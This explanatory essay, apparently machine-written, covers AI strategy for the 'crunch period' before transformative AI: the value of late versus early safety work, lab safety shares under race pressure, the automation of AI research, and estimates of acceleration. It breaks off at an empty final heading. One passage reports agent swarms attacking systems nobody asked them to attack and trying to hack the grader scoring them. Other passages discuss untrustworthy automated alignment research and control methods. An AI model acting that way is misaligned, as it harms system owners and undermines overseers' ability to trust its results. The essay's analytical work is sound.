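# Safety capacity during the crunch period just before transformative AI

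## What is the crunch period, and what is the argument about it?

The crunch period is the last stretch before transformative AI, when AI already does much of AI research and decisions about safety are most urgent. One argument in AI strategy, the study of how people should prepare for very capable AI, is that safety work is worth most in those last months or years. The argument also holds that competition is most likely then to pull companies' staff and computers towards making AI more powerful. If both claims are right, the safety work may be missing when it matters most, and researchers outside the companies might serve as a backup.

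### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky set out the concept for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which gives three ways AI could qualify. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other world-changing technology. It could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. A technology built around AI, such as mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, could also cause a change that large. None of these requires AI to match people at everything, so transformative AI could arrive before artificial general intelligence, which could perform any intellectual task that a person can.

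*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of "transformative AI" and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. This complicates planning for the crunch period, because the period is defined by the arrival of transformative AI, and people living through it cannot be sure how much time is left.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but which companies count changes as the technology does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute.

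Compute is the processing capacity that a lab uses to train models, run them and experiment on them. A lab has a limited amount at any time, and chips that are serving customers or training the next model cannot also run safety experiments.

Capabilities work is the research and training that make AI models more capable. Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Safety work includes alignment work as well as monitoring, testing and protection against misuse. A lab's safety share is the fraction of its compute or staff that it devotes to safety work.

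The line between safety research and other work is blurry in practice. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research in 2024, raised this problem in an interview that the careers charity 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025. She asked what would count as safety research if a law required labs to use half their compute for safety, and who would check each team's work. She thought enforcing such a law would take regulators with far more technical depth than governments have.

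Automated research is AI research that AI agents carry out with less and less human direction. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, for instance by writing code, running it and deciding what to try next. Agents can work on capabilities or safety. Cotra pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give them a growing role in keeping later models safe.

### What people have meant by "crunch time"

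People once used "crunch time" to mean the whole of the present century, which they compared to the hour before humanity's final exam. In 2021, people in the alignment field began discussing how to prepare for "final crunch time", the last few months to few years before transformative AI. They started from an existing claim that most alignment work will happen at the very end, once capabilities researchers have solved most of their hard problems and everyone can see what sort of system needs aligning. If so, the main job in earlier years is to equip the people who will do that work.

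The practical suggestions were that alignment researchers should have access to the newest systems and hold positions from which their work could be used in the finished product. They also included learning machine learning and perhaps computer security beforehand, and getting used to picking up new tools, which might arrive every month. Someone proposed fire drills, in which an organisation would spend a week acting as if a lab had just announced a breakthrough. Readers soon dropped the word "final" and used "crunch time" to mean the shorter period.

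In his note *Slowing AI* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman places crunch time shortly before labs deploy "critical" models, roughly the first dangerous ones, and asks whether extra time is worth more then than earlier. He cautiously answers yes, but says it depends on what the time is for, and that the size of the difference is unclear even for a single goal. He adds that many of the advantages of being near the end exist only if people realise they are.

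Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, instead used the term "endgame safety" for whatever safety work people have not done, or could not do, before they have dangerous algorithms in front of them. He agreed that some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can test code that does not exist yet. But he rejected the inference that researchers should save their resources for later.

Some of these writers use "crunch time" to mean a stretch of calendar time, while others use it to mean a period when alignment research becomes much more productive. In one exchange, the two meanings led to opposite conclusions. One participant used the second meaning and concluded that crunch time had not started. Another doubted that research would ever speed up that much, thought the next generation of models might already be critical, and concluded that crunch time had begun.

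The later term "early crunch time" refers to the period between a lab training its first model that could cause a catastrophe if used carelessly and the lab putting that model to work internally. People who use the term expect about 90% of the "actual" safety work to happen then. Safety researchers' time would be scarce, because each day of delay might cost the lab a billion dollars in revenue, and the lab might have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now. Months of practice beforehand would be worthwhile if they saved days during this period, even if the practice models were poor substitutes for the dangerous one.

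There may be no clear gap of this kind. A lab that keeps swapping models and tools in and out of a larger system could pass the dangerous point and not notice until long afterwards.

Defining the crunch period by calendar time is safer. If the definition includes higher productivity, the first step of the argument below is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it.

### The argument in six steps

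Cotra set out most of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin. She said that once AI has automated AI research, systems that could easily take over the world might by default arrive in about 12 months. During that time, she wants labs to shift as much AI labour as they can from capabilities work to protection. If the plan fails, she thinks the most likely reason is that labs never do this. Wiblin noted in his summary that none of the companies had committed to redirecting a specific amount of AI labour.

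The full argument has six steps, and different evidence would refute each of them.

1. Alignment work is worth most late, because researchers then have the systems that they need to align and better AI to help them. This is wrong if methods that researchers develop on weaker models carry over to stronger ones with little loss, since an hour of work would then buy about as much in an earlier year. It is also wrong if the important problems take years however many people join in, which is what Byrnes expects of conceptual research.

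2. The period is short. Several years of heavily automated research with no sharp rise in the pace of progress would count against this. So would successful pacing, meaning a deliberate slowing of capabilities work so that safety work can keep up; Cotra would like the transition to take ten years or more instead of one. The step can also be too true for the argument's good. If the period lasts only days or weeks, nobody has time to redirect anything, inside the labs or outside them.

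3. Automated research does not remove the shortage. To overturn this, someone would have to show AI agents advancing alignment as fast as they advance capabilities, with results that people can trust. Much depends on how human and AI effort combine, which is the subject of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. If total output is a sum, H + A, then enough AI work (A) makes up for a lack of human work (H). If it is a product, H × A, because people have to direct and judge what the AI does, then ten times the AI labour with a tenth of the human understanding leaves output where it was.

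4. Race pressure draws compute and staff to capabilities work. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster, at the expense of safety, because a rival might get ahead. Labs already employ many human researchers and put a small minority of them on alignment, so one might expect them to treat AI researchers the same way. Labs can reply that their models are not yet dangerous enough to justify a switch. Records of labs holding or raising their safety shares while rivals drew level would refute the step. A falling share would not be enough to prove it, because there are other ways for the switch not to happen. Wiblin raised one of them: a company that had not planned ahead might debate the matter until the window had closed.

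5. Lab capacity may therefore fail when it is needed. This follows only with a further premise about how much work the problem takes. Suppose alignment turns out to be easy enough for a small team to finish in time. Then labs could neglect it badly and still get away with it. A lab that kept finding and fixing serious faults in its strongest models, on schedule and with few people, would be evidence for that happier case.

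6. Independent capacity could make up part of the loss. The term covers the people, money, compute and model access for safety work that no frontier lab controls. The hope comes to nothing if labs keep their best models to themselves, if compute costs more than outsiders can pay, or if labs ignore what outsiders find. Cotra's bet was that early in the period the leading companies would be within about a month of each other and would still sell access. She was very unsure about what would follow.

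Competition affects the last step in two opposite ways. The more compute labs want for their own research, the more outsiders have to pay for it, so the pressure that leaves safety teams inside a lab short of compute also makes the insurance more expensive. But Cotra also argued that a lab with close rivals and investors waiting for earnings has to keep selling its models. A lab far ahead can keep its models secret. In a close race, outsiders might therefore find it easier to get the best models but harder to get chips.

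### A falling share and a growing shortfall

The complaint that safety will lose out can mean that the safety share falls, or that safety work grows too slowly for the need. Cotra's illustration contains both. She imagined a lab with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable human workers, of whom perhaps 100 work on safety, a safety share of 0.1%. She said that 100 may be more than the lab had before, but she worried that it would be very little compared with the speed at which everything else was moving.

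Either thing can happen without the other. The numbers in this table are invented to show how.

| | Researchers, human and AI | On safety | Safety share of researchers | Safety researchers the problem requires | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 100 | 50% |
| Share falls, shortfall closes | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 100% |
| Share holds, shortfall grows | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 20,000 | 25% |

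If a lab has a research workforce of W, a fraction s of it works on safety, and the problem requires N safety researchers, then coverage is sW/N. Coverage falls whenever N grows faster than sW, which can happen whether s is falling, steady or rising. This measure assumes that AI and human researchers are interchangeable. If human judgement is the bottleneck, true coverage is lower than the figures in the table.

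The two claims also need different evidence. A lab can work out s and W from its payroll and compute logs. There is no such record for N, so evidence of a shortfall tends to come from people who cannot get through their work. In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that the pace of development and soaring compute costs were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models, just as the models were becoming harder to measure. Some testers said they were getting far less time than before. This is decent evidence of a growing shortfall in testing, which is one part of safety work. It is not evidence about whether any lab's safety share fell, because testing can fall further behind even while a lab raises its share.

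Spending a steady share of research effort on safety might be enough. If AI labour multiplies safety work along with everything else, a lab that always spends 5% of its effort on safety will do much more safety work just as its models become more dangerous. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the safety problem gets harder, which a promise to hold the share at 5% doesn't affect. In the last row of the table, the lab keeps that promise but does only a quarter of the safety work required. To close the gap itself, it would have to raise its safety share to 20% of its researchers, or slow its capabilities work enough that the safety work required stopped growing faster than the safety work it does.

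## Is alignment work worth most just before transformative AI?

The argument's first step, that alignment work is worth most late, probably holds for testing and repairing the dangerous systems themselves. It is much less likely to hold for slow conceptual research or for the preparation that late work depends on.

### The case for late work

Researchers who work just before transformative AI can study the systems that matter, or similar ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compared work on the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently as agents and could do little deceiving or cheating, so researchers had little relevant misbehaviour to study. By 2026 they had plenty, including an incident Amodei describes in which a swarm of agents attacked computer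 systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. He thinks that an extra year or two for alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He has an interest in this view, since it implies that Anthropic was right not to slow down earlier, but his point about how little the old models could do is hard to dispute.

Researchers working just before transformative AI also have to guess less about its design. Someone working on alignment ten years earlier has to guess the design, and a method built for the wrong one may be worthless. Stein-Perlman adds in *Slowing AI* that a lab can only spend the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make a particular model safe, once it has that model.

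Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts numbers on the idea. Before artificial general intelligence exists, safety researchers have only precursors and theory to work with, and in most of his scenarios Bostrom assumes that they cut the risk of catastrophe by 5% or 10% a year. Once the system exists, he assumes a "safety windfall" in which the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months and then 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. At those rates, the first 1.3 years with the system would remove about 48% of the risk, which would take more than 12 years at 5% a year.

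These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured anything like them. The windfall also requires a lab to hold back a finished system while its researchers work on it. On Bostrom's figures, a lab that waited only one month would remove about 10% of the risk. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), lists a related plan among the reasons people might have for not slowing AI down early. The plan is to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. Anyone relying on it has to be confident that they will be able to stop.

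### Nearsightedness, course-setting and growth

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a more general reason for waiting, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk mattered more, that the danger lay in a different part of AI, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Later tools might also have made the job easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

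He thought some other kinds of work were worth more when done early. One is course-setting, which means working out whether a field is heading in the right direction and changing course if it isn't. If people are training specialists for one risk when they should be training generalists, each year of delay wastes more effort. Another is self-improvement, such as education or making an organisation run better, which helps in every later year.

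Growing the movement can be even more valuable. An hour of recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work by other people, some of whom will recruit in turn. Ord thought early work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much. But growth levels off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Ord also favoured some early technical research, mainly because it shows whether the risk is credible and helps attract academics.

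Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. His advice changes as that time runs out, because growth needs years to compound. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has funded much AI safety work, at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a community takes roughly three to seven years to double, so recruiting is far more useful if transformative AI is 15 years away than if it is 18 months away. The note concludes that people who can work directly on preventing AI takeover should focus on scenarios where AI research is fully automated within a few years, while funders have more influence if automation takes somewhat longer.

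Ord thinks people in the field underrate slow projects, such as foundational research and training students. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps about 80% of its expected value. But he also says safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of doing it now. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has special advantages but still argued for a balanced portfolio.

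### Why an uncertain date favours early work

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted Ord's considerations and added that nobody knows when the work must be finished. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on the problem, but if it comes early, only those already working on it can help, so each accounts for a larger share of the total effort.

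His first model compares an extra unit of work on safety in case AI comes soon (S, within 20 years) with a unit of work in case it comes later (L, 20 to 70 years away):

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of the extra work, p is the probability of each case, and r is the total work people will do on the problem before the deadline. The term n is how relevant work done now will be, which allows for nearsightedness. The r terms come from Cotton-Barratt's assumption that when people have no idea whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done. An extra unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/r, so it adds a tenth as much when the total is ten times larger.

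Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though the early case was much less likely. But his second model, which assumes that work today attracts more work tomorrow, gives 0.66, making work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable. Each ratio comes from between five and eight people's guesses, and he warned that swapping one person's guesses for another's might reverse the answer.

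For any given arrival date, nearsightedness still favours a late hour of work over an early one if both are available. Early work gains value because the late hours may never come, or may come before anyone has noticed that the crunch period has started. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a 2022 model of philanthropic spending from the Center on Long-Term Risk, likewise favoured spending more straight away.

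### Work that has to be done in order

Some work has to be done in sequence, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord called this serial depth, and he was less certain about it than about anything else on his list. He thought deep research might need many successive stages, but the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of at most a couple of years.

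Nate Soares, who worked on alignment theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the delay could be far longer. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagines that alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people cannot shorten a chain. If AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If someone makes AI arrive two years sooner, the project fails, even if doing so gets all 900 parallel researcher-years done.

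Soares used the example to answer people who expect a rush of talent at the end. They say that even if few calendar years remain by then, there will be a great many researcher-years, because the best minds will want to work on a misaligned system once one exists. Soares replied that some ideas need one person to spend years rebuilding the concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity, and others need a new generation who grow up with a flawed framework and then replace it. He argued that a field that has to do this three times will not finish in five years, however important it has become.

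One reader objected that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, while engineering speeds up readily when enough people join in, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle. Another reader pointed out that rough practical know-how might be enough to align AI at about human level, which could then help align its successors.

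The 25-year figure is invented, and Soares was writing before AI agents could do much research. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person could finish a 25-year chain of reasoning in two and a half years, which is still too long for a one-year crunch period. Anthropic's alignment researchers have written that a definitive solution could easily take many years and that adequate success in time is unlikely.

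### Spending months to save days

Supporters of early practice experiments hope that months of work now will save days in the crunch period. They agree that the exact numbers from today's experiments mean little. But the experiments may show which of two techniques to try first, and they also produce software that the team working in the crunch period can reuse and show who is good at what.

The numbers in this example and the table are invented. Suppose 10 researchers spend three months on early experiments. At 21 working days a month, that takes 630 researcher-days. If the experiments later save a team of 50 people three days each, they save 150 researcher-days. The early work is worthwhile if a late day is worth more than 630/150 = 4.2 early ones. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the early work at 630 days.

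| Assumption | Late researcher-days saved | Early days that one late day must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 late researchers save three days each | 150 | 4.2 |
| They save one day each | 50 | 12.6 |
| Only 10 late researchers, saving three days each | 30 | 21 |
| Half a chance that the experiments help at all | 75 on average | 8.4 |

If the safety team is small at the end, each late day is worth more, but fewer people benefit from the saving, so the break-even point rises.

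AI assistance complicates the calculation further. Suppose AI makes the late team ten times as productive, so that a late day is worth ten early ones. If the experiments still save three days each, they save the equivalent of 1,500 early days, which easily justifies the time spent on them. But if the saving consists of software that AI could write ten times as fast, the team would have lost only 0.3 of a day each without it. The saving then falls to 15 late days, worth 150 early ones, which is far less than the time the experiments took. Early experiments are worthwhile when they save time on things that AI won't speed up much, such as learning which results to trust.

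A lab might instead value the early work by the revenue it gains from launching sooner. If each day of delay costs $1 billion in revenue, saving three days is worth $3 billion. The 630 researcher-days of early work cost $1.26 million at $2,000 a day, so the return is more than 2,000 times the cost. This calculation holds only if the lab would have delayed the launch until the safety work was finished. If the launch date was fixed, the lab could use the three days for more safety work but would earn no extra revenue.

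Weak experiments can also do harm. One critic argued that people will take their results too seriously and enter the crunch period confidently mistaken, which is worse than having no idea. If the experiments in the example have a 50% chance of saving each researcher three days and a 20% chance of losing them three, the average saving is 45 researcher-days and the break-even point rises to 14. Supporters of the trade concede that junior researchers in particular tend to read too much into such results. Some researchers think today's best work is already worth as much, day for day, as work in the crunch period. If they are right, the trade in the example fails, and the best reason to run early experiments is what researchers learn from them now.

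### Do newer models make alignment research more productive?

A newer model might help because it is a better thing to study or because it is a better assistant.

There is some evidence for the first of these. A commenter on Soares's note gave an example from image recognition of how some things become visible only above a certain level of capability. People cannot make much sense of the features that small networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those that larger networks learn from photographs.

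But work on much weaker systems has also produced useful methods. In 2017, researchers proposed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* points out that this method proved crucial five years later in making language models useful. This counts against the comparison with bacteria, though a method that makes models helpful may not keep a far more capable one under control. In a 2023 forum exchange, another sceptic noted that researchers were still trying to understand the insides of models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. On that view, the field already had plenty to study, and newer systems would only add to the backlog.

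The evidence that models help as assistants is stronger. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, current models can write the code for an alignment experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. Anthropic went further and had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. However, the agents had a clear score to improve, the share of the gap between a model's starting performance and perfect behaviour that a method closed, and much alignment research has no such score.

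Researchers estimate much smaller productivity gains from AI than the tenfold figure in the example above. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, cites self-reported gains of about four times from one source and about two times from another, and notes that both figures come with strong caveats. Suppose a team had run experiments in 2023 to save days in 2026. AI assistance alone would make each saved day worth two to four days in 2023, and the top of that range is just short of the 4.2 needed in the basic case. Better knowledge of what to work on could easily make up the difference.

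The main doubt about AI assistants concerns work that is hard to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that automated alignment research could contain undetected systematic errors, and that people could combine even correct results into overconfident claims of safety. Errors could go undetected partly because optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so asking a second copy is a weak check. A participant in the 2023 exchange said that a manager who isn't an expert and can't tell which assistants are competent and well-intentioned cannot safely delegate the hard parts. Better assistants don't remove that difficulty, and more persuasive ones could make it worse.

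How much this matters depends on what people know when the assistants arrive. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that if human understanding multiplies AI labour, what a researcher learns today could be worth ten times as much in the crunch period. One person who replied to the essay doubts that supervision by subject experts will be the bottleneck for long. On this view, methods for monitoring and controlling AI would help researchers more, because labs could then use stronger models at the same level of risk, which would benefit every project. Both sides recommend work that has to be done before the crunch period.

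### What can wait and what cannot

Testing a particular dangerous model and fixing its faults can only happen late. Projects that consist mostly of engineering can often wait too, because AI agents will make them faster. As one researcher illustrated it, spending six months on ten small projects and then two months on a big one, with better AI, is better than spending seven months on the big one now. The software and working habits for using those agents can't wait as long. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that people can already automate many routine safety processes and prepare for AI that does the research itself, though he doubts that current models can do that research.

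Methods for overseeing AI systems that do research have to exist before anyone relies on those systems, and people who can judge the results need years of training. A lab that leaves both until the crunch period will have a great deal of AI labour and no good way to tell whether the work is sound.

Conceptual research is a harder case, because starting now may not be enough if the work takes decades and may be unnecessary if AI can do it in weeks. Vladimir Nesov, in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), argues for starting anyway, because AIs could continue unfinished research. Even a very incomplete theory would help people direct them and would leave less to the AIs' own judgement. One reader replied that short timelines still cut the value of such research by perhaps a factor of ten, and that a mistaken theory might misdirect the AIs. Both points seem right, and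 they support a modest amount of early conceptual work, chosen carefully and written up so that someone else could continue it.

Even alignment work that is most valuable late may have to be repeated. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, describes a series of stages, each of which must give people enough time to make the next generation of AI safe. If labs use each generation to help align the next, a fault that researchers miss in an early model can spread to its successors, and a late increase in safety work might begin with AI assistants that are already untrustworthy.

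## Has the crunch period begun, and how long could it last?

The crunch period has probably begun at Anthropic, where AI already does much of the AI research, and OpenAI seems to be in a similar position. Nobody can confirm this yet, because the definition also requires transformative AI to come next. How long the period lasts depends on how much research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. The best estimate so far, which covers one lab, is that the speed of progress has roughly doubled.

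### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that the company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase by November, up from the low single digits at the start of 2025.

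OpenAI uses a different measure and reports that, by November 2026, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. In September the company said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Google reports that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

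Anthropic's 26% comes from a scale that the research group Epoch AI proposed, which resembles the grades for self-driving cars. It has six automation levels:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI |
| AL1 and AL2 | People, with lesser or greater help from AI |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction, while people make the decisions and join the pieces together |
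| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction, while people supervise |
| AL5 | AI, with no human involvement |

More than 90% of Anthropic's research work was at AL3 or above in August, and none of it was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic produced these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, then sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A Claude model therefore judged how much of the work Claude did, and a consistent bias in its judgement would affect the whole index.

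The index's thresholds can also make a steady change look sudden. If many tasks were near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved a quarter of the company's work into AL4 within six months. The rise is still large, but it doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful.

### Why these figures do not give the pace of progress

A lab could automate most of its tasks and speed up only a little, because the remaining ones hold everything else back. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If AI takes over a fraction a of the working time and does that part s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

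1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

If AI took over 26% of the working time in a process and did that work instantly, the process would run only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would run ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Anthropic's percentages describe tasks, not hours, so they can't be used directly in this calculation. But the calculation shows why a lab gains more from removing each human step than from removing the one before, which makes the last few steps matter most. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

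Counting output, by contrast, tends to exaggerate the gain. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the real gain in productivity was unclear and human code review had become a bottleneck. OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays would mean nearly seven times as much total labour only if an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's.

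Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, don't settle the question either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out tasks such as choosing which idea to pursue. A model that scores well may still save a research team little time once the team has worked it into its routine.

### How much faster progress has become

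To measure the pace of progress directly, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

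The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

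METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is running at twice its old pace, it would be running at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

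Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable motive. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

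Anthropic's public account was more cautious. In August it said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

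The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial unless a lab has tied a decision to the number. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. So neither the lab nor an evaluator with unusually good access could be certain whether an official marker of the crunch period had passed.

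### Time horizons

METR's other measure needs no access to a lab's records. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

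P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, since P is one half when t equals h.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would grow from 27 hours to 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, in roughly 15 months, by early 2028.

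A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of all tasks of that length, so someone who leaves it alone for 27 hours can't expect good work. For work that has to succeed 80% of the time, the limit is much shorter. If b is 1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, the limit is a quarter of the horizon, or just under seven hours.

Results also depend on the type of task. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist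 who studies AI evaluation, said the results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

Other tests show a gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and its performance in jobs. Epoch AI's staff gave models tasks from their own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65%. In a similar, earlier test by an Epoch researcher, the AI failed every task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people often share METR's chart with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, even though the underlying tasks are software engineering.

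A measure of software tasks is less misleading for the crunch period than for the economy as a whole, though, because so much AI research is software work. The weak results on judgement are harder to dismiss, and suggest that people will stay involved in the research for some time, either choosing directions or correcting agents that chose badly.

### How years of progress could fit into months

In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems improve AI so quickly that advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether software alone could cause one. The lead author works at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and the co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

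They describe a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better systems. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about the running cost of today's systems, one frontier lab's current compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas labs now employ thousands. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a lab can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as it exists.

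Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists summarise this as r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, progress fades even with a growing AI workforce. At 1, it continues at a constant rate, and above 1 it accelerates.

A simple model shows how r affects the pace of progress. In it, the quality of AI software, A, equals E^r, where E is all the research effort that has ever gone into the software, so doubling E multiplies A by 2^r. The model assumes that after full automation, with compute fixed, the size of the workforce is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). The table gives the improvement in software that would double this growth rate.

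| r | Software improvement needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The pace never doubles |
| 1.2 | 64 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 1.9 | 4.3 times |

Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at the present rate would then take about five weeks. But the results vary widely across that range (see the table), and the data behind the estimates are thin.

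### What could slow it down

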